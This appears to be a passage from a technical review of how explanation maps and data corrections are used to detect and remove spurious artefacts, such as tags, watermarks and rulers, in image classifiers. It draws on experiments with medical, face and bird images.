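A more recent paper, *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025), compares 15 ImageNet models by the smallest set of pixels that is enough for each to keep its answer, rather than by attribution scores. The Inception models needed about 24% of the picture, the ResNets about 14%, and the largest ConvNext and EVA models only 5% to 8%. The models with the small sets were also more accurate, at 88% to 89% against 80% to 84%. A small set could mean that the model recognises an object from very little, or that it has found a shortcut, and Kelly and colleagues mention overfitting as a possibility. We can't tell which from the size of the set alone, so it should not count for or against a model.

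For pretrained models, Kauffmann and colleagues, whose study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, took a more useful approach. They explained the similarities a model finds between pictures, which an auditor can do before there is any classifier. A pretrained model turns each picture $x$ into a list of features $\phi_k(x)$, and a common measure of similarity multiplies the lists term by term:

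$$s(x,x')=\sum_k\phi_k(x)\,\phi_k(x')$$

Suppose two pictures of trucks both have the value 2 for a feature that responds to vehicles and 4 for one that responds to lettering. Their similarity is 2 × 2 + 4 × 4 = 20, and lettering accounts for 80% of it. An attribution method can trace each product back to the pixels of both pictures. The researchers used this approach to find the printed text on COVID-19 scans and the logo on garbage trucks.

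A classifier built on a pretrained model may not use such a feature. If lettering is equally common in all classes of the team's own data, training is unlikely to give the feature much weight. But if lettering is associated with one class, the model already supplies a strong shortcut, and choosing among several classifiers built on that model is unlikely to avoid it. The team then needs a different pretrained model or different data.

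In the X-ray experiments of Haynes and colleagues, the DenseNet pretrained on ImageNet did better than the one pretrained on chest X-rays on the ordinary test, but worse on outside data. If a team has pictures from outside its own collection, it should use them to choose the pretrained model, whatever the maps look like.

### When group accuracy should decide

Once a team knows the artefact and can label which pictures contain it, the team should choose between models by worst-group accuracy, which measures the failure directly and needs no mask or attribution method. Bang and colleagues trained one smile classifier on biased data and another on balanced data. On the pointing game, the biased-data model scored 0% and the balanced-data model 26.3%, which leaves the choice between them open to argument. Their worst-group accuracies were much further apart, at 15.0% and 90.8%.

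The difficulty is having enough examples. With two validation images per minority group, as in the experiments of Delzer and Bender, a poor model that is right on 30% of such images gets both of them right with a probability of 9%. If a team compares 20 independent models of this kind, the chance that at least one has a perfect score is

$$1-0.91^{20}\approx 0.85$$

If a test has two images from a minority group, a good model that classifies 80% of such images correctly has only a 64% chance of getting both right. The more models a team compares, the more likely it is to select one that scored well by chance. To measure an accuracy of about 80% to within ten percentage points, the team needs around 60 images from each minority group.

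Cross-validation makes better use of the available images. A team can divide its 1,000 images into five parts and train five times, holding out a different part each time. Every image is then used once for validation, including all ten minority images in each group. But this evaluates the training procedure across five models, not the single model that will be deployed, and ten images still give only a rough estimate.

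Substitutes that need no group labels work only under certain conditions. When group labels are missing, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where a model does worst. This would catch a tag-reader if the tag appeared on half of class A and almost all of class B, because the model would be wrong on half of class A, but it would miss the tag-reader in the original example, which scores 98% on both classes. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports good worst-group results after selecting by ordinary validation accuracy, provided that the validation data resemble the test data. Plain accuracy is therefore enough if the team already has a validation set in which the artefact does not help.

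When a team suspects an artefact but has too few minority images, it can create more by editing existing images, then compare the candidate models' spurious scores. Two hundred images with a pasted tag are better evidence of reliance on that tag than two real minority images, as long as a control patch does not have the same effect.

If nobody has found an artefact and the accuracies are too close to separate the models, the team may choose the one with higher alignment, provided that the candidates share an architecture, their maps are computed with the same method and settings, and the mask covers every feature that a competent person might use. The difference in alignment should also be larger than the difference between several copies of the same model, and the chosen model should score higher than an edge filter. In the example with ten cells, the team would then deploy the 93% model.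 It should first check where the other model's remaining 65% of relevance falls, since a feature that recurs there may be an artefact worth testing in both models.

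## Extending and correcting the dataset

If all the candidates have learned the same artefact, the team has to change the data, and the right change depends on the fault. Hägele and colleagues studied this with networks that detect tumours in images of stained tissue. They deliberately created or exaggerated three faults, so they knew in advance what a useful map should show.

### Three faults in tumour images

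One dataset contained 2,116 tiles of breast tissue, each 200 pixels wide. The labels described only the cell in the middle of each tile. A network can do well on such data by using only the middle. The test tiles have the same layout, so test accuracy does not reveal the problem. The researchers exaggerated the effect by leaving out the random shifts that developers often apply to training images. The maps then showed relevance concentrated at the centre, both on single tiles and on average over the test set. On other images, the network sometimes missed cancer cells that were not in the middle.

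To fix the problem without new images, the researchers trained a second network on random crops of 120 by 120 pixels. Each crop includes the middle of the 200-pixel tile, so the label stays correct, but the labelled cell can be anywhere from 20 to 100 pixels from the crop's left edge. Relevance spread more evenly, and the area under the ROC curve rose by 5%, which Hägele and colleagues cautiously call a trend. Elsewhere in their study, they use this area to measure how well the relevance picks out individual cancer cells, so the increase may reflect better maps rather than more correct diagnoses.

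The case closest to a watermark is the small square that the researchers put in the corner of every tumour image. Its colour was so close to the tissue stain that people could hardly see it in some images, but the map of a single affected image revealed it. The researchers reported no results for a repaired dataset. No healthy image had the square, so the dataset contained no exceptions that a team could use to correct it. The team would have had to overwrite the corner in every image or add the square to healthy images as well.

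Real counterparts include folds and tears in the tissue, and also immune cells called lymphocytes. These often gather in tumours, so a network may learn to look for them instead of for cancer. The researchers had planted nothing for their ordinary melanoma detector, but it still gave lymphocytes small positive scores in two of five test images. Without those two images, the area under the curve for recognising cancer cells rose to 94%. Nobody can crop lymphocytes out of a tumour, so the natural remedy is to add images that show lymphocytes without cancer.

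The third fault was a lack of necrosis, or dead tissue, in the training data. Necrosis is common on slides but has no bearing on whether other cells are cancerous, so a pathologist who marks training examples may well leave it out. Hägele and colleagues trained one melanoma detector without necrotic samples and another with them. The first detector's maps showed large parts of the necrosis as evidence for cancer. Across five images with one to five necrotic areas each, the average relevance was positive in half of the areas and varied widely between them. For the second detector, the average relevance stayed roughly constant. The researchers measured this effect only on the maps.

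To find this fault, the team has to run the model on images from outside the training set, such as whole slides that nobody has annotated. Maps of the training images would not have revealed it, because every training image was sound. A pathologist who sees a map mark necrotic tissue as cancer can then request new samples of that tissue, labelled as not tumour and preferably from several patients. Hägele and colleagues suggest repeating a cycle in which the team checks the maps of many unlabelled images, asks experts to annotate only those where the model fails, adds them to the training and test data, and trains the next version. This saves expert time, which is usually the scarcest resource. Without new images in the test set, the team could not tell whether the fault had been fixed.

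The researchers point out that the method finds a tissue type missing from the dataset only if the model gets that tissue wrong. If the missing type is a rare tumour that the model scores as healthy, the map will show no evidence for cancer where there should be some, and a reader who looks only for suspicious highlights will miss it.

### Breaking the link between a tag and a class

Suppose a dataset has 500 images in each of two classes, and a tag appears on 10 images of class A and 490 of class B. Delzer and Bender used these group sizes in their symmetric tasks. The table shows how several possible changes affect the four groups.

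| Change | Class A, no tag | Class A, tag | Class B, no tag | Class B, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 490 | 10 | 10 | 490 |
| Collect the missing combinations | 490 | 490 | 490 | 490 |
| Delete the tagged images | 490 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Cover the tag's corner in every image | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| Paste the tag onto 480 images of class A | 10 | 490 | 10 | 490 |
| Keep equal numbers from each group | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

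Collecting 480 tagged images of class A and 480 untagged images of class B balances the data completely and nearly doubles it, from 1,000 images to 1,960. This is the best change if the team can afford it and such images exist, because every image is real and some of the new ones can go into the test set. A partial extension also helps. With 90 more images in each of these minority groups, a classifier that reads only the tag is right on 490 of the 590 images in each class, or 83% instead of 98%. Adding just 16 images to each group would bring its score below the 95% of the sound classifier that it beat in the opening example.

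The new images should come from the same sources as the old ones. If all the tagged images of class A came from a newly recruited hospital, the network could learn to recognise that hospital and treat its tags as an exception.

Covering an artefact is suitable when it lies apart from the intended features, as a tag in a corner does. The team has to treat all the images alike, because covering only the 500 tags with a grey patch would make the patch as strongly associated with class B as the tag was. Anders and colleagues warn that deleting the tagged images, though it may seem simpler, also discards the useful features in them. Here it would leave class B with 10 examples.

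Adding the artefact to the other class works when the artefact is easy to copy. Once the tag appears on 98% of both classes, it no longer helps predict the label. In the example, this leaves only 20 untagged images, so it is better to paste the tag onto copies and keep the originals.

In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) tested a related method on skin-lesion classifiers. They inserted text into some training images of one class. To correct the resulting shortcut, they found the direction in the network's hidden values that corresponded to the text, added it to every training image's hidden values, and retrained the last layers. One network, EfficientNet-B0, improved from 30.2% to 79.4% accuracy on images with the text, but its accuracy on the original images fell from 90.8% to 87.3%. On images with the text, ResNet-18 improved only from 35.6% to 45.3%, and VGG-16 from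 19.1% to 21.0%. Retraining the whole network on edited images might work better, since the earlier layers could then change too.

Reweighting leaves the images as they are and makes errors on the minority groups count for more. In the example, each minority image would need a weight of 49, because 10 × 49 = 490. The weighted data are balanced, but the network still sees only ten different examples of each rare combination. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, with $w_i$ for the weight of image $i$, gives for each class

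$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{(490+490)^2}{490+10\cdot 49^2}\approx 39$$

The 500 images are therefore worth about as much as 39 equally weighted ones. Reweighting also has no effect once a network has memorised its training images, because multiplying an error of zero by 49 still gives zero. It is a reasonable choice when the minority groups have hundreds of images and the team cannot alter images or collect more.

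Changing the class proportions in training also changes which errors a model makes. When Hägele and colleagues drew 80% of each training batch from tumour images instead of half, the detector found more of the tumours but raised slightly more false alarms, and its overall score stayed similar.

### Generating the missing images

A counterfactual image is a picture that software has changed just enough to reverse the classifier's answer while keeping it realistic. Delzer and Bender tested counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which uses such images to add examples to the minority groups.

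In their task with smiling faces, a bold watermark usually accompanies a smile. The software starts from an unsmiling face with a faint watermark and looks for a small change that makes the classifier output "smiling". The new picture will show a smile if the classifier relies on the mouth, or an unchanged mouth and a bolder watermark if it relies on the watermark. A teacher, normally a human expert, then judges whether the person is smiling. The procedure discards pictures that show a smile, because the dataset already has plenty like them. It keeps the others with the label "not smiling", because the dataset lacks unsmiling faces with bold watermarks.

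With this procedure, nobody has to name the artefact or label the images that contain it. It can also work when a minority group has no images, as was the case in earlier experiments by Bender's team. However, it requires computation and the teacher's time. Delzer and Bender generated four pictures for each training and validation image, or about 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000 images. At ten seconds each, a human teacher would need about 11 hours to judge them.

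They compared CFKD with four other methods, each applied to the same biased network:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups on which it does badly.
- P-ClArC removes the direction that represents the artefact from the network's hidden values.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for responding to that direction.

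The table gives the average group accuracy on test images, the mean of the accuracies on the four groups. All the methods except CFKD received the true group labels.

| Task and variant | Before | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 94.5% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 61.3% | 52.1% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 91.5% | 92.4% | 85.2% | 77.1% | 73.9% |
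| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 65.9% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 58.2% |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% | 73.0% | 73.1% |
| Blond hair, asymmetric | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 76.9% |
| Tissue, symmetric | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 72.1% | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| Tissue, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
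| Follicles | 72.5% | 83.9% | 79.8% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 82.7% |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets and second on two. It raised average accuracy across all nine from 64.7% to 84.1%, compared with 78.9% for RR-ClArC and 68.8% for DFR. It was also the only method that helped much with hair colour. But a high average can hide poor accuracy on individual groups. On the symmetric smiling task, CFKD raised worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 51.2%, which is still about as good as guessing.

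The experiment's design may explain part of CFKD's lead. The teacher was a second network trained on a balanced version of the data, so CFKD benefited indirectly from minority images that the other methods never had. A team without a balanced dataset could not train such a network, though a competent human would supply similar knowledge. Bender also co-invented CFKD. The study corrected only one biased network per dataset, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences.

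DFR was particularly limited because it had only eight training images per group on eight of the nine datasets. The network had usually memorised these already, so there was almost nothing for retraining to correct. The follicle dataset was the exception, with 93 images per group. The network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly, and DFR raised average group accuracy by ten points. This is only indirect evidence, because follicles differ from faces in many ways, but it supports collecting even a modest number of minority images before trying more elaborate methods.

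On the asymmetric tissue images, CFKD did not improve average group accuracy, and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not find out why. The generated images looked plausible to them, and some had changed cells while others had a changed colour cast. But they could not tell which images a pathologist would call cancer, so they could not check the labels. DFR, the simplest method, gave the best average group accuracy on these images.

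All the methods except CFKD need group labels, which a real team often lacks. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the corrections with labels from SpRAy, the procedure that clusters explanation maps. On four of the nine datasets, the labels were too poor to use. The averages for the other five are:

| Method | With true labels | With SpRAy's labels |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
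| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |

On these five datasets, the uncorrected networks averaged 63.7% and CFKD 85.0%. The losses from SpRAy's labels are small on average but large in some cases. RR-ClArC's result for the follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. On the symmetric smiling task it fell from 68.7% to 57.0%. The correction had worked in another of its 20 best candidates by validation score, which would have done about as well as the model chosen with true labels, but the wrongly labelled validation images led to the choice of a worse one. If a team can check only some of SpRAy's labels by hand, it should start with the validation images.

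### Edits that leave traces

An edit removes an artefact only if the network cannot detect the edit itself. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) replaced everything around each skin lesion with the same average background and covered the lesion with a black box. The images then differed in almost nothing except the size, shape and position of the box. Networks trained on them still separated malignant from benign lesions with an AUROC of 0.67. Lesion size can be a valid sign of malignancy, but these photographs are not on a common scale, so the size of the box is a poor measure of the lesion's real size.

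*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, the October 2026 study that argues for cleaning the data, tries to avoid such traces by taking pictures apart into pieces. Software first learns a dictionary of small patterns, which for handwritten digits are mostly bits of pen stroke. It then writes each picture $x$ as a weighted sum of a few of these patterns $d_j$ and a remainder $r$:

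$$x=\sum_j\alpha_jd_j+r$$

An attribution method can assign relevance to the patterns as well as to pixels. The software removes a stripe that crosses a digit by subtracting the stripe's patterns, each multiplied by its weight. The digit's strokes under the stripe stay in the sum, whereas a grey bar over the stripe would cover them too.

The researchers put a horizontal stripe, a dotted line or a small signature as a watermark on every training image of the digit 6 and trained small networks. They then removed the patterns, pixels or other elements that overlapped most with the watermark, trained again, and tested on images where the watermark appeared equally often on all digits. After cleaning with the dictionary, accuracy came within 0.7 percentage points of networks trained on clean data for the stripe, 0.0 for the dotted line and 0.2 for the signature. The best results required removing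 1.0% to 5.8% of the patterns.

The other methods did worse because they left artefacts in the images. Replacing single pixels or square patches with a placeholder produced sharp edges and grey areas, and the maps of the retrained networks still highlighted the place where the watermark had been. Three methods that break a picture down into waves distorted the whole digit, and the retrained networks appeared to respond to the distortions. On the stripe and the dotted line, networks retrained using these three methods or the patch method did no better than the original network.

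This is a promising result for an easy case. The researchers told the software exactly where the watermark was, but an auditor would have to find it. They also used a test set without the shortcut to choose the best number of patterns to remove, and a team that had such data could train the model on it. It is unclear whether the final networks were trained from scratch, as the main text describes, or fine-tuned from the old ones, as the supplement describes. This matters for the claim that a cleaned dataset protects later models. The images were only 28 pixels wide, and the researchers acknowledge that the dictionary may have to grow exponentially as images get larger.

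### When the remaining clues are enough

Removing one artefact perfectly may change little if the data contain others. With the voice recordings of people with dysarthria, for example, a classifier did just as well after researchers had equalised the loudness. Bissoto and colleagues found a similar problem in photographs of skin lesions. In 2,594 images from the ISIC archive and 872 from a teaching atlas, they marked seven kinds of artefact by hand: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink marks and patches stuck to the skin. None of the seven correlated strongly with malignancy. But when they replaced the background around the lesions with the average background, the AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.815 on ISIC images and from 0.835 to 0.771 on the atlas.

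They suggest two explanations. The first is that the network may combine many weak clues. For example, a majority vote of seven independent clues, each right 60% of the time, is right 71% of the time, but a team checking the clues one by one might dismiss them all. The second, which they consider more likely, is that the network relies on differences between cameras or procedures that people cannot see. In that case, no list of visible artefacts could be complete.

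Bissoto and colleagues built "trap sets" to test whether a correction works. In the training images, the artefacts correlated strongly with the diagnosis, and in the test images the correlation was reversed. An uncorrected ResNet-18 scored 0.447 on the test images, slightly worse than guessing. Replacing the background raised this to 0.624 but lowered the score on the atlas from 0.722 to 0.705. Hair, bubbles and rulers often lie across the lesion, so replacing the background cannot remove them, and it can remove useful information about the surrounding skin. A method that trains the network not to use the artefacts reached only 0.514 on the trap test images but raised the score on the atlas to 0.760.

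The researchers concluded in 2020 that existing methods were not ready for skin-lesion models. Delzer and Bender's results show that the methods have since improved but can still fail for no obvious reason.

Corrections inside the network can also damage useful features. In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) give the example of hurdles in horse photographs. A network may represent the bars of a hurdle and the stripes of a zebra in similar ways, so suppressing hurdles can make it worse at telling zebras from horses. They propose suppressing the artefact only when it is present or when the network predicts the class associated with it. Changing the data instead also carries risks, and they cite earlier work in which cleaning introduced new biases and retraining strengthened shortcuts that nobody had labelled.

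### Repeating the audit

After any of these changes, the team has a new model and has to audit it again. Pahde and colleagues work in a cycle in which they look for suspicious clusters of maps or suspicious channels, locate the artefact in the images, correct the model, and test it on images with the artefact pasted in. In the example below, they correct the model with a training penalty on gradients in the area of the artefact, but a team that changes its images instead can follow the same cycle.

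It helps to search with more than one method each time. In a network that estimates children's age from X-rays of the hand, the channels showed that the network relied on the letter "L" that radiologists place beside the hand, while SpRAy produced no cluster for it. The dataset's makers had scaled all the hands to a similar size, which made the letter larger for younger children. A team could remove this clue by covering the letter in every image.

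Pahde and colleagues went through the cycle three times with VGG-16 on skin lesions, correcting for ink marks, then plasters, then rulers. They kept the earlier penalties in place so that the network would not relearn the old artefacts. A team that extends its data should likewise keep the old groups balanced while it collects images for a new one. The table shows the share of relevance on each artefact and two of the accuracies.

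| Corrected so far | Relevance on ink | Relevance on plasters | Relevance on rulers | Accuracy with pasted rulers | Accuracy on original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4% | 45.5% | 24.2% | 68.7% | 80.1% |
| Ink | 13.1% | 35.0% | 21.3% | 68.4% | 80.0% |
| Ink and plasters | 12.8% | 16.8% | 16.8% | 68.6% | 79.7% |
| Ink, plasters and rulers | 14.6% | 15.7% | 8.5% | 71.8% | 79.9% |

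The cycle reduced the relevance on all three artefacts with almost no loss of accuracy on the original images. Accuracy on images with pasted artefacts improved only modestly. After the third round, it was still 5 to 8 points lower than on the original images, although some of the gap may arise because a pasted ruler or plaster can cover part of the lesion.

Changes in the maps did not always match changes in accuracy. In the first two rounds, the relevance on rulers fell by almost a third, but accuracy on images with pasted rulers stayed the same. When the researchers corrected EfficientNet-B0 for the inserted text, accuracy on images with the text rose by 49 points, although the share of relevance on the text went from 63.9% to 65.6%. An auditor who checked only the new maps would have thought that the correction had failed, so each round also has to test the classifier on the edited images.

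## How often maps reveal an artefact nobody suspected

A team may search its maps, test a few suspected artefacts and find nothing wrong. This is reassuring only if the search would probably have found an artefact if one existed. The team cannot estimate that probability from an ordinary dataset, because nobody has a complete list of the artefacts in it.

To test whether explanation maps reveal artefacts, researchers plant one themselves. They add a mark to the images of one class, train a network on them, and edit images to confirm that the network relies on the mark. They also train a sound network for comparison. Since they know which network is faulty and which pixels carry the artefact, they can measure missed artefacts and false alarms.

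### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

The best-known experiment of this kind is the 2022 study in which Adebayo and colleagues introduced the spurious score. Its three tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays and recognising ten breeds of dog. The artefacts were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background, and each accompanied a single class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag read "MGH" and marked children who had not reached puberty. The researchers used the spurious score to distinguish faulty models, which relied on an artefact, from sound ones.

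They then compared maps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They used four measures:

- **Known artefact:** how closely the faulty model's map of an image with the artefact resembles an ideal map that highlights only the artefact. A high value means that someone who knows what to look for should find it.
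- **Unknown artefact:** how closely the two models' maps resemble each other on an image without the artefact. A high value means that nothing in the faulty model's map would alert an auditor.
- **False alarm:** how closely the two models' maps resemble each other on an image with the artefact. A high value means that an auditor could easily take the sound model for a faulty one.
- **False alarm against the ideal map:** how closely the sound model's map of an image with the artefact resembles the ideal map. This should be low, because the sound model doesn't rely on the artefact.

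The table gives the results for the tag. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients differed from the plain gradient by at most 0.10.

| Images | Method | Known artefact | Unknown artefact | False alarm | False alarm against ideal map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
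| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

The known-artefact values look less encouraging beside the last column. On the dog photographs, the sound model's gradient map resembled the ideal map more closely (0.76) than the faulty model's did (0.71). An auditor who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about which model relied on it. Clark and colleagues later found much the same with watermarks. Guided backpropagation had the highest known-artefact values, but also the highest values on the other three measures, where high values are bad.

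The unknown-artefact values are harder to interpret. A value of 0.37 indicates weak similarity, so the two models' maps did differ even on images without a tag. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown artefact. That is reasonable, because an auditor normally has only one model and would have to recognise the problem from that model's map alone. The difference may also be unrelated to the tag. Maps from two sound models trained from different starting points might differ just as much, and the study gives no figure for that.

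For the blurred background, the known-artefact value fell to between 0.13 and 0.35 across all methods and tasks, so the maps failed even for someone who knew about the blur. The exact size of the failure is uncertain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for the hand X-rays under a measure the paper does not define. Even a perfect map could only have highlighted the background, without showing that the blur was what mattered.

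The study also tested two kinds of explanation that are not maps. In testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the user collects images that share a feature, such as a hospital tag. The software finds the direction in the network's hidden values that corresponds to this feature and measures how sensitive a class score is to it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes, but only when someone tested for them. It did not detect the blur. The scores for other concepts, such as the joints of the hand, did not indicate a problem. The second kind of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. It could expose the tag if the auditor started from an image with a tag and noticed that the top-ranked training images had one too.

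### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to judge models that classified dog breeds. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group of participants about possible spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

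| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the warned participants who saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. TCAV probably had an advantage because it scores a named concept, whereas someone viewing a map has to work out what the highlighted area means.

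The maps had some effect on participants who had received no warning. Their median rating for the faulty model was 3, compared with 4 from participants who saw no explanation, a statistically significant difference. But 3 is the middle of the scale and would probably not stop a deployment. A one-point difference is also weak evidence in this study, because warned participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty model one point higher than the sound one.

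SmoothGrad was the only attribution method in the user study, so another method might have done better. Still, Im and colleagues also found no significant benefit when people used SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps to choose between two networks.

### Five artefacts in bird photographs

A high spurious score shows that an artefact can decide the answer, but the model may still use other features, so an ideal map that highlights only the tag may be too strict a standard. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier experiment with dogs and birds on matching backgrounds. A network trained on those pictures could classify them by the animal alone or by the background alone, so nobody could say which one a correct map should highlight.

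They solved this by making the artefact the only feature that could predict the label. They collected 1,200 photographs of each of several bird species and paired species that are easy to confuse. They then relabelled each photograph positive or negative at random, with equal probability, and altered only the positive ones. A network that used only the bird would be right half the time, so higher accuracy had to come from the alteration. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 classified more than 95% of the test images correctly.

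The alterations were a blurred edge, a dimmed centre, a band of shifted colours, a band of random pixels, and a watermark of "IMG" and four digits. For these 70 networks, nearly all of the attribution should fall in the region the alteration can affect. None of the five methods achieved this consistently. The best was a gradient-based version of SHAP, a family of methods built on Shapley values. It placed 69% of the attribution in the altered region, which covered 40% of the picture on average.

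An even map would score 40%, so 69% is far from the experiment's target of 100%. But an auditor may not need 100%, because at 69% a pixel inside the region scores on average 3.3 times as much as a pixel outside it, a difference that could well be visible. A bigger problem is that the result depended strongly on the type of alteration, so the average is a poor guide to how well SHAP would do on an unknown artefact.

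Zhou and colleagues also varied how visible the alterations were, for instance by changing the height of the watermark's text from 7 to 15 pixels. SHAP gave larger watermarks more attribution, but people are also more likely to notice those without a map. No other combination of method and alteration showed a consistent trend.

In another experiment, the bird was partly informative. If 70% of the photographs keep their true label, a network that uses only the bird can be right at most 70% of the time. Shapley values divide the credit by averaging each feature's contribution over the possible orders in which the features are added. If the watermark comes first, it raises accuracy from 50% to 100% and the bird adds nothing. If the bird comes first, it raises accuracy to at most 70%, and the watermark adds at least 30 points. The watermark should therefore get at least (50 + 30)/2 = 40 of the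 50 points, or 80% of the credit. SHAP's attribution to the watermark correctly fell as the bird became more informative. For the other alterations, even SHAP, which is meant to approximate Shapley values, showed no such trend.

The researchers ran a similar test on text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative. The networks used attention, which weights the words of a text, and some people read these weights as an explanation. The classifier was more than 97% accurate, yet it gave the articles only 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

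### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object that the measures used by Adebayo and colleagues have no clear zero point. They made artificial maps for a network that relied on a stripe. An ideal map scored 1.000 on the known-artefact measure and a map of pure noise scored 0.965, so a reader who saw only the second score would have taken the noise for an excellent explanation.

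This also casts doubt on the rule of thumb for structural similarity, since Adebayo and colleagues found values near zero for pairs of random images. The formula contains constants that depend on the expected range of values, and maps whose scores are small compared to that range come out as nearly identical, which may explain the discrepancy. A similarity of 0.6 in one study can't be compared with 0.6 in another unless both used the same settings.

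Cardozo and colleagues proposed a different measure. They trained 100 networks that relied on an artefact and 100 that did not. They then trained a second classifier, the detector, on maps from 70 networks of each kind to recognise which kind a map came from, and tested it on maps from the other 30 of each kind. The score is the detector's accuracy, and 50% means that the maps contained no information it could use.

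The images were simple computer-drawn shapes, and the maps were made with integrated gradients. On flat shapes, the detector was right for 80% of the maps when the artefact was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole picture. On three-dimensional shapes, it was right at least 98% of the time for all three artefacts. It did equally well on maps of three-dimensional shapes that had no artefact and came from a class that never had it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in those maps that a person could have used to reach the same answer.

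A map can contain information that nobody notices. Suppose a classifier's reliance on an artefact raises the scores of 100 scattered pixels by half a standard deviation of their normal variation. Someone who uses a single pixel to judge whether the classifier relies on the artefact is right only 60% of the time. But if the pixels vary independently, adding up all 100 scores makes the difference ten times as large relative to the variation, and the judgement is right more than 99% of the time. A person looking at one map sees only ordinary noise, but a detector can learn from labelled examples which pixels to add up.

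Each detector learned from 140 labelled networks, half of which relied on the artefact it had to detect, and the auditor has no such examples. The artefact was unknown only in the sense that the inspected image might not show it. To find artefacts that nobody has thought of, a detector would also have to recognise reliance on artefacts missing from its training. The result therefore does not contradict the user study, but it suggests that better ways of reading maps could help.

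A misleading map can also make people worse at judging a model. In experiments described in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants studied a classifier's predictions alongside explanations, then predicted its answers to new images shown without explanations. They did worse after studying uninformative explanations than after studying none. Expertise in the subject may not help much either. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map, but this last gain was not significant. The study included no planted artefact, so it shows only that the maps improved accuracy little beyond the predictions alone.

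### Classifiers built to be interpretable

Most attribution methods explain a network after training, but some classifiers use the map to make the prediction. Attri-Net, for example, generates a map for each disease and takes a weighted sum of that map to reach its answer. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) compared Attri-Net with five attribution methods applied to an ordinary network, ResNet-50.

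The task was to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. The researchers added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanted obstruction to between 0% and 100% of the positive training images. They tested the maps only on images where adding the artefact changed the model's answer, so the model certainly depended on it there. They measured sensitivity as the share of the artefact's pixels that were among the map's 10% highest-scoring pixels. A random map would score about 10%. They also checked whether the map changed when the artefact was added, since a map that stays the same while the answer changes does not show the reason for the change.

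SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal. SHAP did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the bright lines. This version of SHAP scores whole blocks of the image, and a small tag is likely to fit inside one block. Only Attri-Net's maps let the researchers recognise the lines. Guided backpropagation's sensitivity was similar whether or not the model relied on an artefact, which matches its false alarms in the earlier experiment.

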